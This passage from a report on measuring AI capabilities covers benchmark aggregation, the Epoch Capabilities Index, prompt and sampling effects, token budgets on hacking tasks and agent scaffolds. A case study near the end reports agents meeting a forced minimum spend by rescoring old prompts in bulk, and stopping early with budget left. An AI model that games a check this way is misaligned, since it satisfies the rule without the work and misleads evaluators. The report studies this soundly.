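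*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) analyses this behaviour with voting theory, treating models as candidates and tasks as voters. It distinguishes cardinal benchmarks, which combine numerical scores, from ordinal ones, which combine rankings. Arrow's impossibility theorem, which applies to ordinal benchmarks, states that no rule for combining rankings of three or more candidates can meet a short list of reasonable conditions for every possible set of votes. One condition is that the order of B and C should depend only on how the voters rank B against C. The win rate violates this condition in the example above, where A's score decided whether B was ahead of C.

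The same paper tests seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks. Zhang and Hardt found that the more tasks disagree about the order of models, the more sensitive the overall ranking is to irrelevant changes. *BenchBench* (2024), a software package from Social Foundations of Computation for running such checks, gives two examples of these changes: adding weak models, and altering the metric in ways that should not matter. This sensitivity creates a trade-off between broad coverage and a stable ranking. If every task ranked the models in the same order, adding or removing a model could not change the order of the others. When tasks disagree, overall scores can be so close that a difference in elicitation effort easily changes the ranking.

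*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) finds the same instability in Stanford's HELM results on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. It averages each model's ranks across metrics such as accuracy, response time and answer length instead of across task families, but the arithmetic is the same. In high-school world history, adding Llama-2 to a ranking of 15 models moved Claude 3 Opus from third to fifth, behind GPT-3.5, even though Llama-2 was less accurate than all 15. Llama-2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so of the two only Claude lost a place on speed. *Beyond Arrow* reports such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects. This count shows how widely reversals can occur, not how likely a typical new model is to cause one.

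An alternative is to compare two models at a time and prefer the one that wins on more tasks. The order of B and C then depends only on their own scores, so a gap in A's score cannot affect it. But the comparisons can form a cycle. With A at its ceiling in the table, A beats B on two families out of three, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Gordienko and colleagues searched combinations of accuracy and efficiency metrics and found cycles in 51 subjects.

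They also identify conditions that rule cycles out. One is *single-peakedness*, which means the models can be arranged along a line so that each metric ranks models highest at one point and lower the further they are from it. This held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and metrics. Pairwise comparison is therefore usable on some benchmarks, but evaluators have to check the condition on each one. A gap that changes a ranking can also change whether the condition holds.

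### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Averages and ranks are hard to compare when models were tested on different benchmarks. Old models may have no scores on new benchmarks, and new models may score near the maximum on old ones. The ECI handles this with a latent scale, which can't be observed directly but can be estimated from the scores with a statistical fit. The method comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams.

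Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b[C_m-D_b]\big)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b[C_m-D_b]}}$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, reported as its ECI. $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. A model whose capability equals $D_b$ should score 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ sets how quickly the expected score rises as capability passes that point. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that keeps scores between 0 and 1, so it is nearly flat where a benchmark is very easy or very hard for a model.

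Two benchmarks in the index have the same difficulty, 145.4, and very different slopes.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models sharply if they are close to its difficulty. WeirdML separates them more gently over a wider range.

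*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) first described the method in full. It fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks by least squares, which minimizes the squared differences between actual and predicted scores, and added a mild penalty on extreme values. The index now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks and uses a Bayesian fit, which produces a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope. Epoch AI publishes the mean for each model with a 90% interval.

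The Bayesian fit also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. It assumes that scores vary around the expected score $\mu$ according to a beta distribution, a family of curves confined to values between 0 and 1, with standard deviation

$$2\,\eta_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

Here $\eta_b$ is the benchmark's noise at an expected score of 50%. At 90%, the noise is 0.6 times as large. A model enters the index only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90% after rescaling. Once it qualifies, its scores outside that range count too.

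The formula contains only the difference between capability and difficulty, multiplied by a slope, so shifting or stretching the whole scale would fit the scores equally well. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A shortfall in either model's scores would therefore distort the results for every other model. Suppose weak elicitation made the distance between the two models 5% too short. They would still be fixed at 130 and 150, so every other distance would be stretched, and a model that belonged at 160 would appear at 161.6.

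A gap that all models share largely cancels out, as it does in a plain average. If a poor scaffold moved every model the same distance down the curve on one benchmark, the fit would assign that benchmark a higher difficulty and leave the models' capability estimates unchanged. If only some models have the gap, the fit still treats part of it as benchmark difficulty, so the capability estimates for the other models are too high. Epoch AI's *FAQ* confirms that a model's value can shift slightly when new data on other models are added.

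### The highest score from each benchmark

A model often has several scores on the same benchmark because people ran it with different amounts of reasoning or through different providers. For each benchmark, Epoch AI keeps the highest score among runs of the same named model with the same release date. The resulting ECI is close to an average of the model's best scores, which may come from different settings.

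Epoch AI fitted some of these settings separately in an older table. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36% on a competition mathematics test without extended thinking and 78% with a thinking budget of 32,000 tokens, and its ECI rose from 138.1 to 142.5. That rise is substantial, because a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. GPT-5 had almost the same ECI at medium and high effort, 150.0 and 149.6. It did slightly better at high effort on both mathematics benchmarks in the table, so other results in the fit must have offset those gains.

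Using each model's highest score removes part of the gap caused by uneven elicitation if someone has tried a better setting. It does not help if every run used the same weak scaffold. The highest of several noisy scores also tends to be too high, which favours models that people test often.

The variety of sources makes uneven elicitation likely. Epoch AI ran 13 of the 59 benchmarks itself and took 32 from external leaderboards and 14 from developers' own reports. Its own evaluations use consistent setups, but Ho and colleagues acknowledge that external results generally do not use the same scaffold for different models. Developers may also publish only their most flattering results. Epoch AI argues that independent evaluations reduce the effect of this selective reporting because they are published whatever the outcome, but these evaluations do not ensure that each model ran in a setup that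 suited it.

### What a gap costs on a steep or shallow benchmark

Suppose a model scores 50% on both ARC-AGI and WeirdML, which gives it an ECI of 145.4. A simplified version of the fit can estimate how many ECI points the model would lose if a poor setup lowered one of those scores to 40%. This version uses only these two benchmarks, keeps their slopes and difficulties fixed, and finds the capability by least squares. It is a rough approximation, not Epoch AI's procedure.

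At 50%, each curve rises by $\alpha_b/4$ for every ECI point, which is 5.25 percentage points for ARC-AGI and 2 for WeirdML. If a gap of size $\delta$ (as a fraction of 1) affects benchmark $b$, the estimated capability changes by about

$$\Delta C\approx-\frac{4\,\delta\,\alpha_b}{\alpha_1^2+\alpha_2^2}$$

A 10-point gap ($\delta = 0.1$) lowers the ECI score by $0.4\times0.21/0.0505\approx1.7$ points if it is on ARC-AGI and by $0.4\times0.08/0.0505\approx0.6$ points if it is on WeirdML. Either gap would lower a plain average of the two benchmarks by 5 points.

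The fit stays close to the steep benchmark, ARC-AGI, and leaves most of the discrepancy on the shallow one, WeirdML. If WeirdML were the only evidence, a score of 40% would imply that the model was about 5 ECI points weaker, compared with about 2 for ARC-AGI. But lowering the capability estimate by 5 points would make the predicted ARC-AGI score far too low, which would add a large squared error.

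The gap on ARC-AGI lowers the index more than the gap on WeirdML, and it is also harder to detect. After the ARC-AGI gap, the fitted curve predicts 41.3% on that benchmark, only 1.3 points above the measured 40%, so most of the gap shows up as lower estimated capability. After the WeirdML gap, the curve predicts 48.7% on WeirdML, which is 8.7 points above the measured score and easier for an analyst to notice.

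The full fit also gives noisy benchmarks less influence. If ARC-AGI were twice as noisy as WeirdML, the same kind of estimate would give losses of about 1.2 and 1.8 points, and the order would reverse. The effect of a low score also depends on where the model sits on the curve. Under least squares, a 10-point gap pulls the estimate down only about a third as strongly at an expected score of 90% as at 50%, because the curve is flatter at 90%. With the beta distribution, it pulls about 70% as strongly, because low noise near the top makes an unexpectedly poor score more informative. A careless run on an easy benchmark probably matters more under the present method than it did in 2025.

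A benchmark's influence also depends on whether its creators released it whole or in parts. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that if someone split a benchmark into two of similar difficulty, the fit would in effect count it twice, although the questions and answers were the same. In the two-benchmark example, if WeirdML were split in half, its 10-point gap would lower the ECI score by 1.1 points instead of 0.6. Item response theory normally avoids this problem by using the result on each question, but only total scores are available for many benchmarks.

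The current list contains ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, two versions of OSWorld (a test of computer use), and separate entries for the tiers of FrontierMath. The newer or higher versions contain different tasks, but if a model does poorly on one kind of task because of its setup, related benchmarks can count that weakness more than once. Epoch AI prevents the most obvious double counting by using only the corrected FrontierMath score when a model has taken both the old and the new version. An index with fixed weights avoids the problem if its publisher splits a test's weight among the parts when dividing it.

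### Residuals and specialisation

The difference between a model's actual score and the score that the fit predicts is called the *residual*. An analyst looking for under-elicited models might search for large negative residuals, on the reasoning that a generally capable model with a poor software score must have had a poor software setup. The difficulty is that it may just be bad at software. Write $\hat S$ for the predicted score, and use the earlier symbols for the ceiling, gap and noise. Then

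$$S-\hat S=\big(P^*-\hat S\big)-g+\varepsilon$$

The term in brackets is specialisation, the difference between the model's ceiling in this family and the ceiling predicted from its general capability. If the predicted score is 50 and the measured score is 40, the residual is −10. Ignoring noise, that residual could come from specialisation, the elicitation gap or both.

Ho and colleagues found clear patterns in the residuals of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which includes images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. They call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks involving images. They cite a similar finding by Epoch's Greg Burnham, who used principal component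 analysis, a method that finds the few patterns accounting for most of the variation in a table of numbers. The first pattern roughly corresponded to general capability. The second, which Burnham named "Claudiness", combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

Specialisation is a plausible explanation, particularly because the pattern recurs across several models from the same developer. But those models may also share elicitation gaps. A coding scaffold that suits one Claude model may suit the next, and a tool for handling images may cause trouble for both. Running every model in the same scaffold would not distinguish between these explanations, since Starace and others found that the same change of scaffold can affect one model's score much more than another's. An analyst would need to improve the setup and see whether the residual shrank.

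Small residuals do not prove that a model was well elicited. If poor elicitation lowered all of a model's scores by the same amounts as a lower capability would, the fit would underestimate the model's capability and still predict every score correctly.

### One number or several

A single scale predicts benchmark results fairly well. Ho and colleagues report that their fit explained an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results, and 71% on those with more than 25. They also tested the scale against METR's time horizons, using about 60% of the models to fit the relationship and the rest to check it. Estimated capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a typical 62% for a single benchmark. FrontierMath reached 97%, but it had only about ten models in common with the time-horizon data, which makes a high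 figure easier to obtain by chance.

Even when a score predicts well, it may be unclear what it measures. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, asks whether benchmark scores reflect the capabilities people think they do. Kearns analysed OpenLLM Leaderboard results on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and reasoning tasks. In a standard factor model, one dominant factor appeared to reflect mainly the language models' size. Kearns then built a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities, which in turn produce the scores, with some measurement error. This model fitted better on measures that penalise unnecessary complexity, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on new tasks better than a method based on scaling laws, which relate performance to model size.

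This result does not transfer directly to the ECI, which covers many closed models whose developers also differ in how they train them after the initial stage. Another weakness is that most of the OpenLLM Leaderboard's thousands of models are adapted from a small number of originals, according to *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026). Still, the warning about shared causes applies, because anything that raises a model's scores on most benchmarks at once will look like general capability. Size does this, and elicitation effort could too if developers and evaluators put more work into some models than others on most benchmarks.

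Krumdick and colleagues' own data offer a cleaner test of whether one dimension is enough. They ran 65 models on 109,564 questions from 163 tasks, all within one evaluation framework. Their model keeps a general ability and adds several narrower ones. The probability that model $m$ answers question $x$ correctly is

$$\sigma\big(\alpha_x(\Theta_{m,g}+\langle\Theta_m,K_x\rangle-\delta_x)\big)$$

where $\Theta_{m,g}$ is the general ability, $\Theta_m$ is the list of narrower abilities, $K_x$ sets how much the question draws on each of them, and $\delta_x$ is its difficulty. (The angle brackets mean that each narrower ability is multiplied by its weight and the results are added up.) After seeing a model's answers to just 16 well-chosen questions, Krumdick and colleagues could predict its scores on 112 unseen tasks with an average error below 7 percentage points. With 128 questions the error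 fell below 6. A one-dimensional version did worse.

Because all the models ran in the same framework, differences in scaffolding cannot explain why the extra dimensions helped, though the framework may have suited some models better than others. The main analysis left out reasoning models, whose scores depend heavily on how long they are allowed to think, so it provides little evidence about the models for which elicitation effort varies most.

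The two findings are compatible. A general factor accounts for much of the variation, and further dimensions add information about models that are unusually strong or weak in one area. Epoch AI accepts that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI while being very capable in its own field. That may be tolerable for comparing broad progress, but the ECI, like a plain average, can hide the strength that matters when someone is deciding whether a model is dangerous at offensive hacking.

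Estimating several dimensions takes more data than estimating one. The 1,324 scores in the 2025 fit filled about a fifth of the 6,802 possible combinations of model and benchmark. If a model enters the current index with four scores, those scores give a usable estimate of one capability, but hardly of four separate ones. With enough data, a coding dimension would limit how much an elicitation gap in coding could lower the estimate of a model's general ability, though the coding estimate itself would still be too low.

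## Prompts, repeated sampling and token budgets

An evaluator can often raise a model's score without building any agent software, by rewording the prompt, letting the model reason for longer, allowing several attempts at each task, or raising the token budget. Each method helps some task families much more than others, so using it on all of them still leaves unequal gaps between measured scores and capability.

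### Wording and answer format

Even a simple multiple-choice test has no standard prompt. Epoch AI compared how four evaluation libraries run GPQA Diamond, a 198-question version of GPQA. Their default temperatures differ too. (*Temperature* controls how random the model's choice of each next token is. At 0 it takes the likeliest one.)

| Library | What the prompt asks for | Default temperature |
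|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness | Step-by-step thinking | 0 |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | Step-by-step thinking, then the letter on a last line in a fixed format | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | The final answer as a letter | 1.0 |
| Groq's openbench | The letter on a last line in a fixed format | 0.5 |

Epoch AI then ran one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, with various prompts and temperatures, and its average score ranged from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, because six points on this test is only about 12 questions and repeated runs of a single setup varied by about as much. The test was too small to detect any effect the wording may have had.

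A test with more questions gives a more precise estimate. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. One prompt simply asked for the answer, another told the model to act as an expert tutor and follow a set method, and a third allowed only a single letter in reply. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6% respectively. Scores that high leave little room for a better prompt to help, but the scores of the two smallest models, about 57% and 63%, also varied by no more than 1.5 points between prompts.

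Models that answer with little or no reasoning are more sensitive to changes in the prompt. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the right answers. For each kind of alteration, the table gives the largest fall in accuracy, averaged over the benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Model | Typos and spacing | Stray characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrasing |
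|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal thinking) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Each figure is the worst result among several variants, so a typical loss would be smaller. Evaluators also don't put typos in their prompts on purpose. The table is therefore more useful for estimating how much a careless prompt can lower a score than how much a careful one can raise it. Stray quotation marks and line breaks are a more realistic concern than typos, because evaluation code can easily introduce them.

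Changes to the prompt accounted for more than half of the variation in whether answers were right on MMLU and GPQA, while differences in question difficulty accounted for most of it on the other four benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so their figures for prompt sensitivity include some randomness in the models' answers.

In *Brittlebench*, a single alteration changed the order of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that 28 of 34 models did worse on paraphrased MMLU questions, but that their order stayed largely the same. The two findings are compatible because one swap between neighbours counts as a changed order, and because the alterations that disturbed rankings most in *Brittlebench* were quotation marks and line breaks rather than paraphrases.

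Some apparent sensitivity to wording comes from the grader. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried 12 prompt templates on seven mostly small models. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, they first scored each open model by the answer option it rated most likely. Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation fell to 0.5 points when another language model judged Gemma-2's written answers instead. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave scores about as steady as the judge's. When a grader is rigid, fixing it may recover more of a model's score than rewriting the prompt.

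Scoring by likelihood is fragile because the wording of an option affects the probability the model assigns to it. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports that scores rose by 5 to 9 points when only the correct option could benefit from rewording. A fair test has to reword every option. Choosing the best prompt after seeing the scores can inflate a result in a similar way.

A stable average can also hide changes in the answers to many individual questions. Hua and colleagues had people check Gemma-2's answers to 50 GPQA Diamond questions under all 12 templates. The answers were all right or all wrong for only 52% of the questions.

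*Few-shot prompting* includes worked examples in the prompt to show the model what a finished answer should look like. The examples probably help most in families with an unusual answer format, and least where the model only has to pick a letter. In *Brittlebench*, model rankings were generally more stable when the prompt included examples, but stray characters still lowered performance by up to 27% in those prompts.

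### Temperature and reasoning effort

The best temperature depends on how many attempts the model gets. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found that a small coding model did best at 0.2 with one attempt per problem and at 0.8 with 100. A low temperature keeps the model close to its likeliest answer, which is usually its best single guess. A higher one makes the attempts more varied, which helps when only one of them has to work. At temperature 0, repeated attempts are nearly identical, so taking more of them gains almost nothing. The values 0.2 and 0.8 may not suit current models, but the same reasoning applies.

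Reasoning effort sets how much a model thinks before it answers. When Ku switched thinking off in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, accuracy fell by up to 8 points, mostly on logical reasoning questions rather than reading comprehension. The effect can be far larger in competition mathematics, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 36% to 78%. The models and tests differ, so the sizes aren't strictly comparable, but both results suggest that thinking helps most when an answer depends on a chain of steps.

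Evaluators should check that the reasoning-effort setting takes effect. Epoch AI ran gpt-oss through several hosting companies and found that the service forwarding the requests did not pass the setting to one of them, Amazon Bedrock. The model performed the same there at all three effort levels, and someone who saw only those results would have concluded that effort made no difference.

### Estimating success over several attempts

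*Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds. Suppose an evaluator makes $n$ attempts at a task and $c$ of them succeed. Chen and colleagues estimate pass@k as

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k}=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator is the number of ways to choose $k$ attempts from the $n$, and the numerator is the number of those choices that contain only failures. With 10 attempts, 3 successes and $k=5$, there are 252 choices, of which 21 contain only failures. The estimate is $1-21/252=0.917$. The evaluator calculates this estimate for each task and averages the results over the family.

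Estimating pass@$k$ as $1-(1-\hat p)^k$, where $\hat p=c/n$ is the observed success rate, gives a biased result. Suppose the true success rate is 0.3, so that the true pass@5 is 0.832. The formula gives exactly 0.832 when the evaluator sees 3 successes in 10 attempts, but other runs of 10 will produce more or fewer successes. A shortfall in successes lowers the estimate by more than an equal excess raises it, so over many runs the formula averages only 0.76. The estimator of Chen and colleagues gives 0.5 after one success, 0.778 after two and 0.976 after four, and it averages 0.832.

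A task family's average success rate is even less informative about pass@k. In an invented example, two families both average 20% on one attempt. In the first, each task is solved with probability 0.2, while in the second, a fifth of the tasks are always solved and the rest never are.

| | One attempt | Two attempts | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 20% of the time | 20% | 36% | 89% |
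| A fifth of tasks always succeed | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The 89% is $1-0.8^{10}$. If the elicitation budget covers ten attempts and a way to recognise a success, the families' ceilings are at least 69 points apart, assuming that no other elicitation would raise the second family's score. The single-attempt average therefore does not determine the ceiling. A second attempt at each task is enough to tell the families apart, because both attempts succeed on 4% of tasks in the first family and on 20% in the second. An evaluator who publishes only the family average leaves out this difference.

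### Voting and checkers

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k attempts is right, but someone using the model still has to find the right attempt. Chen and colleagues measured the difference on short programming problems, with 100 attempts at each. Their best model produced at least one correct program for 77.5% of the problems. When they instead picked the program with the highest average log-probability per token, it was correct for 44.5% of the problems. A single attempt solved 37.7%.

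Majority voting takes the most common answer among the samples. It needs no checker, but it works only if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. In the invented family where every attempt succeeds 20% of the time, voting over many attempts would approach 100% if the wrong answers were all different, but would approach zero if one wrong answer came up 30% of the time on every task. Pass@10 is 89% in both cases. Ku found that voting over five samples made no meaningful difference on the law school test, where the strongest models usually had the right answer already.

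Voting and reward models, which are trained to score answers, also stop improving long before pass@k does. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 answers per problem from Llama-3-8B on MATH. Between 100 and 10,000 answers, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. Over the same range, the best result from voting or a reward model rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

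Some of those right answers may be lucky guesses. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solved 0.27% of MATH problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. Many of these problems have short answers that a model can guess. Competitive programming solutions are much harder to guess, and no Pythia model solved any of those problems in 10,000 attempts.

Pass@k is usable in practice when an automatic checker can test each attempt. In formal mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean does this. In capture-the-flag tasks, finding the hidden text proves that an attempt succeeded. In software, unit tests can check each attempt, and Brown and colleagues raised DeepSeek-Coder-V2's success on SWE-bench Lite, a software-repair benchmark, from 15.9% to 56% by allowing 250 attempts per task. But a benchmark comes with its own tests, while a programmer fixing a new fault may have to write some first.

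McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter attempts that shared the same total token budget. The last column is a judgement about ordinary use, where nobody has the benchmark's answer key.

| Benchmark | One long attempt | Any of ten shorter attempts | Gain | Automatic checker in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 28.3 | No |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 18.9 | Rarely |
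| Terminal-Bench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 6.3 | Often |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 2.8 | Sometimes |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 2.8 | If good tests exist |

For HealthBench, these figures count an answer as a success if it scored above the median. The two largest gains are in the families where a user would find it hardest to pick out the right attempt; a patient who receives ten medical answers, for example, can't run a program to find the best one.

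Splitting the token budget helps only if each attempt is long enough to make progress. Ten attempts overtook one at a total of about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench, but this took at least 23 million on SWE-Bench Pro. The newest models also gained less from extra attempts. On FrontierMath, three of them did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, though this could be chance because there were only twelve problems.

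A checker can also help during a single attempt. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly and, in half the runs, told them whether each submission was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On FrontierMath, it added 7.5 and 5.3. Such feedback is realistic for code that a model can run, but much less so for an open-ended question to an expert. Without feedback, someone has to choose among the submissions. Counting only the first or the last submission lowered scores on most benchmarks. A small pilot suggests that a language model could choose well enough to recover much of that loss on some benchmarks.

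*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out that a checker that accepts wrong answers puts a limit on accuracy that more sampling cannot remove, while one that only rejects some right answers makes the search longer. If a model is right 1% of the time, and the checker accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, only about 17% of the accepted answers will be right, however many attempts the model makes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) adds that a checker's error rate can change with the model that produces the answers, so evaluators should measure it again for each new model. It also warns against assuming that a majority vote among several judges will converge on the truth.

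### Longer token budgets

An agent that can read, act and correct itself may keep making progress for millions of tokens. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, models attempted private hacking tasks with up to 50 million tokens each. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Models released in November 2025 made better use of the extra tokens than older ones.

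Success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of points. In AISI's illustration, a model scores 5% at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, a gain of 25 points over about 4.6 doublings, or a little over 5 points per doubling. An evaluator who stopped at 2 million tokens would report that the model was very weak at hacking. Runs cost only about $10 each on average, and all cost less than $60, but reliable estimates need many runs. Five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model at the average price.

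One reason for the steady rise is that longer tasks need more tokens. Across hacking and software tasks, AISI found that agents used thousands of tokens on a task that a skilled person could finish in a minute, millions on an hour's work, and billions on a week's work. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a slightly larger one lets the model finish a few more. *The Last Ones*, a simulated attack on a computer network, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

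The other reason is that extra tokens help when an agent can detect and correct its mistakes, for example after a failed exploit or a failing test. In a medical conversation, it may have nothing to check its answer against, so further tokens add little.

The next table shows how flat the score curves were at the largest token budget McFadyen and colleagues report. As in their paper, a curve counts as nearly flat if a tenfold increase in tokens adds less than 1 point. The hacking results are for models released between April 2025 and April 2026, from OpenAI's o3 to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The other five benchmarks all used the same six models: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4.

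| Benchmark | Models | Largest budget (tokens per attempt) | Had the curves flattened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag tasks | 10 | 50 million | No, all ten were still rising |
| The Last Ones | 5 | 100 million | For two models |
| Terminal-Bench | 6 | 10 million | No, all six were still rising |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 6 | 30 million | For about half |
| FrontierMath | 6 | 10 million | For the two oldest, but generally not for newer ones |
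| Humanity's Last Exam | 6 | 5 million | For five of six without feedback, four of six with it |
| HealthBench | 6 | 10 million | Yes, all six by about 16,000 |

The two models that levelled off on The Last Ones probably did so for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made little progress at any budget, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. When AISI earlier tested an older version of Mythos Preview on its simulated networks, the model was still improving at 100 million tokens. A flat curve can mean that a model is stuck near the bottom or that it has little left to gain, so readers need the score as well as the slope to tell which.

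Measurements of the gain from a larger token budget on the same benchmark can seem to conflict when they start from different budgets. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. McFadyen and colleagues found far smaller gains on the same two benchmarks because they started from the typical published limits of 7.3 million and 16 million tokens, by which point most of the improvement had already occurred.

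There is evidence that the curves eventually flatten. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, finds a plateau past some number of tokens in every release period it studies. It estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computation needs about 25 times as much at test time to make up the difference. AISI also cautions that METR's results suggest the rise may not continue for all software tasks. The hacking curves show that 50 million tokens was too few for those models, but not how much higher the scores would go with a larger budget.

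### Agents that leave their budget unused

A larger budget does not help if the agent stops early. In a June 2026 case study, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 agents to write and gradually improve a prompt that would make a smaller model produce poems to a hidden judge's taste. The agents could submit batches of poems for scoring, and each score used one label from a budget of 100, 1,000 or 10,000. The researchers used five judges with different preferences and repeated the runs several times. Agents with larger budgets used more labels but a smaller share of the total.

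The researchers first changed only the prompt. They added a statement that the judge's preferences were learnable and that near-perfect scores were possible, and separate advice to keep trying different hypotheses. The full prompt raised scores without increasing the number of labels used. At the 10,000-label budget, agents used about 1.3 times as many tokens and slightly fewer labels. With GPT-5.5 as the agent and 1,000 labels, the statement about learnability alone raised the score from 0.133 to 0.412.

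They also tried four changes to the scaffold. The first was a message telling the agent to work harder whenever it tried to finish. In 13 of 15 such runs at the largest budget, the agent replied that it had run out of useful ideas, and on average more than half the labels were still unused. The second change blocked a final answer until the agent had used 95% of its labels, and agents rescored old prompts in very large batches to reach that minimum. The other two changes worked much better. In one, a fresh agent took over at each submission with a summary and the saved files. In the other, the software regularly condensed the agent's history. Combining the handover to a fresh agent with the better prompt roughly doubled the score at every budget.

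The result is strong evidence of a large elicitation gap on this kind of task, but the gap may be a different size on others. All the tasks were of one kind, and the sentence about learnability gave the agent a useful fact that an evaluator facing an unsolved problem would not know. The researchers also report that some approaches failed, including a manager agent that divided the budget among assistants and a long prompt urging the agent to make a real effort. Forcing the agent to spend its budget helped much less than clearing its context, which only the scaffold can do.

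## Scaffolds, tools and the test environment

An agent may call its model hundreds of times during one task, and between calls the scaffold controls what the model sees next. Published estimates of the scaffold's effect on scores range from zero to almost 50 percentage points. Some of that variation comes from real differences between tasks and models, and some comes from faults in the tests.

### One run, step by step

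Take an invented task: a program crashes whenever a file name contains a space, and the agent has to repair it.

The scaffold first assembles the context, which includes standing instructions, the task, descriptions of the tools and perhaps a list of the project's files. The model can use only what is in the context. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) describes two scaffolds for an airline customer-service benchmark. One puts the airline's policy in the standing instructions, while the other leaves it in a file that the agent must open. An unhelpful instruction can also lower a score. Agents on AssistantBench, a set of web-research tasks, are instructed not to guess. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 therefore withheld some answers even though it had found the right information.

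The model replies with an action, such as searching the code for the function that opens files. A simple scaffold carries out whatever the model proposes. A more elaborate one collects several proposals and picks one, which uses more tokens but can avoid running a bad one.

Next, the scaffold extracts the action from the reply and calls the tool. If the reply is in the wrong format, the step achieves nothing. The choice of tools matters too. To change one line of the program, a model with an editing tool can specify the line and supply the new text, whereas a model with only a command line must write a command that edits the file correctly.

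The tool's output then goes back into the context. If a test fails, the model needs the error message, but a scaffold that shortens long outputs may remove it. A scaffold can also avoid losing points by retrying calls that failed for technical reasons.

Eventually the history outgrows what the model can process at once. *Rolling truncation* discards the oldest messages, so the agent may repeat a repair it has already tried. *Compaction* replaces the history with a summary. Some scaffolds also discard the model's private reasoning after each action and keep only a record of the action.

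A run ends when the agent submits its work or reaches a limit on steps, tokens or time. An agent can lose points by submitting too early or by never submitting a working repair. In some benchmarks, the grader runs only if the agent ends the task in a way the designers expected.

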